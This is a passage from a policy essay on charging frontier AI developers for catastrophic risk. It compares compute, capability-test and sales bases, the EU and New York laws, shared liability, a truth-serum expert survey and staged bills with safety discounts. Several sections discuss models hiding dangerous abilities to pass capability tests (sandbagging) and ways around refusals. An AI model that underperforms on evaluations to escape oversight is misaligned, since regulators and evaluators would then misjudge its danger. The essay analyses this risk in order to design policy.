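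Insurers have also done badly with dangers they hadn't imagined. Trout notes that life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, while insurers of business interruption hadn't foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost. Afterwards, the premium per dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. An authority that scores models on how much they help with pathogens and cyberattacks could likewise miss a third danger, and a developer whose model posed only that danger would owe nothing.

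AI also differs from banking and nuclear power in having few developers. The FDIC can compare thousands of banks to estimate how much each financial measure matters, but five or ten AI companies are too few for such estimates. Having so few companies also makes it harder to share costs. To raise the $15 billion that 95 reactors would contribute after an accident, five developers would have to pay $3 billion each. If the disaster bankrupted the developer responsible, the other four would owe $3.75 billion each.

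Frontier developers are few enough that an authority could afford a permanent team of inspectors at each one, which no government could do for every driver. Averages and proxies are most useful when there are too many payers to examine individually, so the case for relying on them is weaker for frontier AI than for petrol.

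## Combining the bases and setting the rate

A charge on compute misses developers who match earlier models with less compute, developers can manipulate capability scores, and sales figures leave out a company's internal use of its models. A formula that combined the three measures might capture some of what each one misses. Legislators already combine them, but only to decide which developers have extra duties.

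### Legal tests with several measures

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate other models using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the size of the training data, training compute, results on benchmarks and capability tests, and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a large effect on the market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

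All three candidate bases are on that list, but the Annex gives them no weights. The Commission can designate a model with modest compute and alarming test results without deciding how many operations a test result is equivalent to, whereas a tax authority combining the bases would have to decide this.

California's SB 53 uses two tests. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and it has heavier duties if its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million. New York adopted the same tests in the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The version that the legislature first passed also covered distilled models, but the final one doesn't. A follower that uses 10^25 operations to distil a dangerous model is therefore outside both laws.

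These laws require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and they fine those that don't, but they put no price on catastrophic risk. A developer that complies owes nothing under California's law, whether its expected external harm is $1 million or $1 billion.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), propose regulating frontier AI companies rather than models or uses. They consider the model the wrong target because developers now combine several models with other software, and much of a system's ability and danger comes from that software and from the computing used to run it. A rule that selects models by their training compute may also go out of date quickly. Regulating uses discourages customers from adopting AI at all, because of the cost of compliance.

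New York legislators proposed a rule of this kind in the RAISE Act 2.0, introduced in late October 2026. The bill would cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years. The new definition is meant to include well-funded companies that haven't released a product, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The bill would also let a state office limit the computing that a developer uses for training and automated research.

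Spending could serve as the base of a charge as well as a threshold. At a rate of 2%, a company spending $5 billion a year on AI development would owe $100 million. It would still owe $100 million if it learned to train its models with half the operations and spent the savings on more experiments. Algorithmic progress would therefore reduce this charge less than it would reduce a charge on operations. A charge on spending would also cover abandoned runs and models that the company keeps to itself.

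Spending includes precautions, so a developer that spent another $50 million on protecting its model from thieves would owe an extra $1 million. The legislature could exempt safety work, but developers would then classify as much of their work as they could as safety. A follower that distilled a dangerous model for $20 million would owe only $400,000, or nothing if the charge began at $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a good case for using the company to decide whom to supervise, but company size is a poor measure of what each company should pay.

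### Who pays for New York's AI office

New York's amended RAISE Act, as published by the State Senate, requires the Department of Financial Services to charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the costs of administering the law. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without paying its share. MultiState notes that California's law has no such charge.

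The Act doesn't say what the shares are proportional to. If the office cost $10 million a year and five developers registered, equal shares would be $2 million each. If the department divided the cost in proportion to revenue, a developer with 60% of the group's revenue would owe $6 million. If it used training compute, the bills would differ again. The department can settle this by regulation. It already divides the cost of supervising cryptocurrency firms using measures of how much they hold for customers and how much they trade, according to CryptoSlate's *New York NYDFS Virtual Currency Assessment Regulation*. Those firms pay four estimated bills a year and then a final correction.

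The choice will make little difference to safety, but it could matter later because the department may have to define and audit one of the quantities that a real risk charge would use. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that large developers must register by 1 January 2027.

### Friedman's shared liability

A formula that combines several measures could also divide the cost of an actual disaster among developers. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when one developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. Each one's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula would approximate from inputs such as compute, parameter count and revenue from AI products.

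Friedman doesn't give weights for the three inputs. If they count equally, a company with 50% of the surviving developers' compute, 40% of their parameters and 60% of their AI revenue has an average share of 50%. If $10 billion of damage remains unpaid, the company owes $5 billion.

Parameter count partly duplicates training compute in this formula, because compute rises with the number of parameters. Counting both mostly raises the share of the charge paid by developers that build large models instead of training smaller ones for longer. Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token, so the rule would have to specify which parameters count. A shorter version of the proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) mentions only compute and revenue.

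Friedman says safer firms should owe less. But with these three inputs, a firm can reduce its share only by being smaller. If it halves its safeguards' failure rate, its share stays at 50%. Friedman offers the inputs as examples, so a legislature could add a safety rating.

Splitting a fixed total also weakens the incentive to cut inputs. If the company with a 50% share cuts all three inputs by 10% and its rivals don't, its share falls only to 47.4%, because total inputs fall too. It saves about $260 million of its $5 billion charge, whereas a constant rate per unit would have saved it $500 million. The saving is smaller because the same total is spread over fewer units, which raises the charge on each unit the company has left.

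The shared liability would work mainly by giving companies an interest in one another's conduct. A company that would owe $5 billion after a rival's disaster has a strong reason to share safety tools with that rival and to demand outside audits. Friedman expects developers to sign safety agreements and suggests an explicit antitrust exemption to allow this. Developers might also insure one another through a mutual company, as large American law firms do, with more cover for members that take more precautions.

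A developer might take more risks if its rivals have to pay for the resulting harm. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the rivals pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own funds. That company is then no better off than under ordinary liability, where the victims bear the rest of the loss. But bankruptcy might destroy a company that was about to make an important safety discovery, or let a less careful company buy its assets. Friedman therefore also considers having the rivals pay earlier, through loans that the responsible company must repay.

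Friedman's scheme only divides a loss that has already happened. It does not influence a developer that thinks a catastrophe impossible, and it depends on a court finding somebody liable. Even the whole industry may be unable to pay for the loss. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A government could use the same formula to divide a charge collected in advance, but it would need another way to set the total.

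### A survey that rewards informative answers

The expert survey that Trout proposes would include the developers who have to pay the charge. A developer knows more about its models than any official does, but it also has the most to gain from understating the danger. To address this, Trout proposes the Bayesian Truth Serum, a survey-scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It pays people according to their answers without anyone having to know which answers are correct, which is useful here because nobody will know for years, if ever, whether an estimated 1% chance of catastrophe was right.

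Each respondent reports two things: their own answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer. The survey offers a fixed set of answers, such as a range of probabilities. The score for the respondent's own answer is

information score = ln(actual share giving that answer / average predicted share)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the average is a geometric mean. Suppose 20% of respondents say the chance of a disaster is above 1%, but respondents had predicted on average that only 10% would say so. Everyone who gave that answer scores ln 2, or about 0.69. If 50% choose the lowest range when the average prediction was 60%, they each score −0.18. A high score therefore goes to answers that are more common than people expected. Respondents also earn points for accurate predictions, which gives them a reason to make the predictions carefully.

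This can reward honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence of what other people think. Suppose each expert studies a type of model and concludes that its chance of causing a certain disaster is either 1.5% or 0.5%. Either 70% or 30% of experts will reach the higher figure, and the two cases are equally likely. An expert who reaches the higher figure should think the 70% case more likely and expect 58% of experts to agree. An expert who reaches the lower figure should expect only 42% to choose the higher one.

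The average prediction will therefore be between 42% and 58%, whereas the true share is 70% or 30%. An expert who believes the higher figure thinks that answer will probably be more common than the average prediction. If everyone else answers honestly, that expert can expect to score about 0.07 by reporting the higher figure and −0.22 by reporting the lower one. The same holds in reverse for someone who believes the lower figure. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody can expect to gain by lying while the others tell the truth.

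The result depends on everyone sharing the same background beliefs and reasoning in this way, which real experts may not do. Trout says the available studies are consistent with the theory but that it needs more testing.

#### Developers' interest in low fees

A developer also cares about its answer because the answer affects its own fee. Suppose there are 100 respondents, the average estimate is 1%, and a developer owes $60 million under a fee proportional to that average. If it changes its answer from an honest 1.5% to 0.5%, the average falls by 0.01 percentage points and its fee falls by $600,000. If the survey pays $1 million per point of score, the developer will lie, because lying costs it only about $290,000 in expected survey payments.

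Trout suggests making the payments much larger. At $3 million per point, the lie would cost about $860,000 and no longer be worthwhile. But academics in the survey would then risk losing more than a million dollars for an honest answer that proved less common than expected. The government would have to cover their losses, or use the higher stakes only for developers.

The alternative is to ignore a developer's answer when calculating that developer's fee. Trout notes that each company could then raise its competitors' fees by giving a high estimate, so an agreement to answer low would be hard to sustain. However, this replaces the incentive to underestimate the risk with an incentive to overestimate it. If four rivals each raised their estimates from 0.5% to 1.5%, a $60 million fee would rise by about $2.4 million. The error is small if developers are only a few of the respondents, which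 is why Trout wants the great majority to be independent experts.

Collusion is harder to stop. Trout would fine it heavily, reward whistleblowers, and ban participants from privately surveying the experts beforehand. An earlier survey would spoil the scoring even if everyone meant to be honest. If they all knew that 55% of experts had chosen the higher figure, they would all predict 55%, no answer would be more common than predicted, and honest answers would earn nothing.

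Under Trout's rules, a company couldn't train a new frontier model unless it had taken part in the latest survey, so a newcomer that missed an annual survey might have to wait up to a year. Trout also suggests a small discount for taking part in several surveys in a row.

The method's greatest weakness is that it rewards experts for answering honestly even when they are wrong. If most of them overlook the same danger, their scores won't show it. Experts' estimates of AI catastrophe risk differ by a factor of ten or more, and there are no past disasters to check them against. The survey is still probably better than asking developers directly, because they would have only reasons to understate the risk.

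#### From probabilities to a schedule

If experts put the chance of a $60 billion disaster at 0.1% for a model trained with 3 × 10^26 effective operations, the agency would add $60 million to the fee for that disaster.

The fee doesn't have to be proportional to compute. If experts thought that ten times as much compute would raise the chance only to 0.12%, the fee would be $72 million instead of the proportional $600 million. This would address much of the concern that a constant rate per operation overcharges the largest models. The agency could also ask experts about a capability class instead of an amount of compute, and set a fee for each class directly.

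### A staged bill

A legislature that wanted to use all three bases could collect the charge in stages, as the figure for each base became known. In an example with invented numbers, a developer plans a training run of 10^26 operations and the agency applies an efficiency factor of 3, so the effective compute is 3 × 10^26 operations.

| When | Calculation | Added | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
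| Before training | 30 units of 10^25 effective operations, at $1 million each | $30 million | $30 million |
| After testing | Multiply by 2 for a dangerous capability class | $30 million | $60 million |
| After a year of use | 2 trillion tokens, at $5 per million | $10 million | $70 million |

The first payment is a deposit, which the agency could refund in part if tests found the model harmless. At 10% interest, tying up $30 million for six months would cost the developer about $1.5 million. That cost is far easier to justify than taking $30 million from a company that has only trained a large model.

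Suppose a follower distils an equally capable model using 10^25 operations. Its effective compute is 3 × 10^25, so its deposit is $3 million. It tests in the same class as the leader's model, which raises the follower's bill to $6 million before any use, a tenth of what the leader owes for the same abilities.

The capability test gave the right result here, but the formula multiplied that result by a compute measure that was ten times too low. Multiplying the bases carries the full error in compute, including any error in the efficiency factor, into the bill. Adding them limits the effect of that error. The table compares the bills before use, in millions of dollars, under three rules. For the dangerous class, the first rule doubles the deposit, the second adds a flat $30 million instead, and the third doubles the deposit but sets a minimum of $60 million.

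| Model | Multiply | Add | Multiply, with a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, dangerous class | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Distilled follower, dangerous class | 6 | 33 | 60 |
| Large model that passes the tests | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Small model that passes the tests | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The minimum closes the gap between leader and follower, but it depends entirely on the test. If the follower's model hides its abilities and passes, the follower owes $3 million instead of $60 million. A leader whose model does the same still owes its $30 million deposit. Compute therefore protects somewhat against sandbagging by large developers but provides almost no protection against sandbagging by small ones.

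Refunding most of the deposit when a large model passes would reduce the developer's cost for a harmless model from $30 million to $3 million, but it would also raise the leader's reward for hiding dangerous abilities from $30 million to $57 million. The agency can't limit the refund to harmless models if its tests don't distinguish them from models with hidden dangerous abilities.

At Heim and Koessler's price for computing, the follower's training run costs about $7 million, so a $60 million minimum charge would stop many followers from starting. That is the right result if each such model causes $60 million of expected harm and earns its developer less than that. If $60 million overstates the harm, the minimum mainly protects the leader from competition.

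The charge on use can be far larger than the other two. A developer that sold 2 trillion tokens a day, instead of 2 trillion a year, would owe $3.65 billion a year at $5 per million. Its deposit and capability class would then hardly affect the total. The rate per token should also depend on the class. An agency might charge $5 per million for models in the dangerous class and nothing for a translation system.

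The total charge may be too low. To charge for the $2 billion of expected harm in Weil's example, the agency would have to multiply every rate by about 29.

### Discounts for verified safeguards

The staged bill is the same however carefully the developer guards its model. The agency could offer discounts for precautions, but each should apply only to the part of the bill that covers the danger it reduces. Strong security makes theft less likely, so the agency might take 30% off the $60 million that the developer owes before release. Good monitoring of customers makes misuse less likely, so the agency might take 40% off the $10 million for use. The total would fall from $70 million to $48 million.

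The agency has to apply the 30% security discount after the $60 million minimum. If it applies the discount first, the minimum brings the bill back up to $60 million. Every developer at the minimum, including all the small followers, then loses any reason to pay for safeguards.

Discounts also work only if the rate is high enough. The safeguard in Weil's example costs $300 million and halves the chance of disaster. A 50% discount on a $60 million bill saves $30 million, so the developer won't buy the safeguard. The bill would have to exceed $600 million for the discount to be worth more than the safeguard costs. At the full $2 billion, the discount would save the developer $1 billion.

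Somebody has to check that the safeguards work. The RAISE Act 2.0 would require independent examiners, licensed by the state, to assess companies' safety practices. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for such laws, told StateScoop that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had limited access to company information and only a few days for their review. Such a limited review would be a weak basis for a discount worth tens of millions of dollars. Examiners would need continuing access, and the agency would need power to withdraw the discount if, for example, somebody published an easy way around the model's refusals. A developer that publishes its model's weights shouldn't get a discount for refusals, because anyone who downloads the model can train it to stop refusing.

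### Jumps at class boundaries

Under the $60 million minimum, a small developer's bill jumps from $3 million to $60 million when its model enters the dangerous class. A developer just above the boundary would spend up to $57 million to get below it. It might remove a dangerous ability, which is what the government wants, or look for a cheaper way to lower the score.

Chance alone can put a model in the wrong class. Suppose a model is classed as dangerous if it succeeds in more than 25% of attempts at a simulated attack, and testers make ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 20% will succeed at least three times, and so be wrongly classed as dangerous, about 32% of the time. A model with a true rate of 30% will be wrongly left out of the dangerous class about 38% of the time. With 100 attempts, these error rates fall to about 9% and 16%.

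A sliding scale makes such errors less expensive. The minimum could rise steadily from zero at a 10% success rate to $60 million at 50%, so each extra success in ten attempts would add $15 million, and no single result would be worth $57 million. But every developer scoring between 10% and 50%, not only those near the old boundary, would gain a little from a lower score.

Whether to use a slope also depends on how harm increases with capability. If a model that completes half of an attack is harmless and one that completes all of it is not, a sharp boundary matches the harm better than a slope. For most abilities, nobody knows where that boundary would be, which is a reason to use a slope.

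Compute thresholds also create jumps in the charge. If a developer owes nothing up to 10^26 effective operations but pays for every operation once it exceeds that threshold, crossing it costs $10 million. The legislature could remove the jump by charging only for operations above the threshold, but this would reduce the deposit in the example from $30 million to $20 million.

### Linked companies

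If a law applies only to developers with both high compute and high revenue, a group could avoid it by training its models in one subsidiary and selling them through another, so that neither meets both tests. New York's law prevents this by adding together the revenue of all companies under common control. Its definition of a "person" also includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which would probably cover subsidiaries that split a training run between them.

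A test of common control doesn't cover companies linked only by contract, such as a firm that trains a model and an independent firm that sells it under license. Under the staged bill, the agency could collect the deposit and class charge from the firm that trained the model and the token charge from the firm that runs it. It could also make the seller liable if the trainer hadn't paid.

The opposite problem arises when one company makes several versions of the same model. Developers often distil their best model into smaller, cheaper ones. If three versions were in the dangerous class and the $60 million minimum applied to each, the developer would owe at least $180 million, although the smaller versions might add little to the danger posed by the first. An agency could instead collect one minimum from each group of companies, much as Congress counts several small reactors at one plant as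 a single reactor.

An independent follower would still owe its own $60 million, but the leader could avoid that payment by buying the follower, so the charge would encourage mergers among the few companies able to build such models. The agency could prevent this by continuing to charge for any model that a company bought rather than developed.
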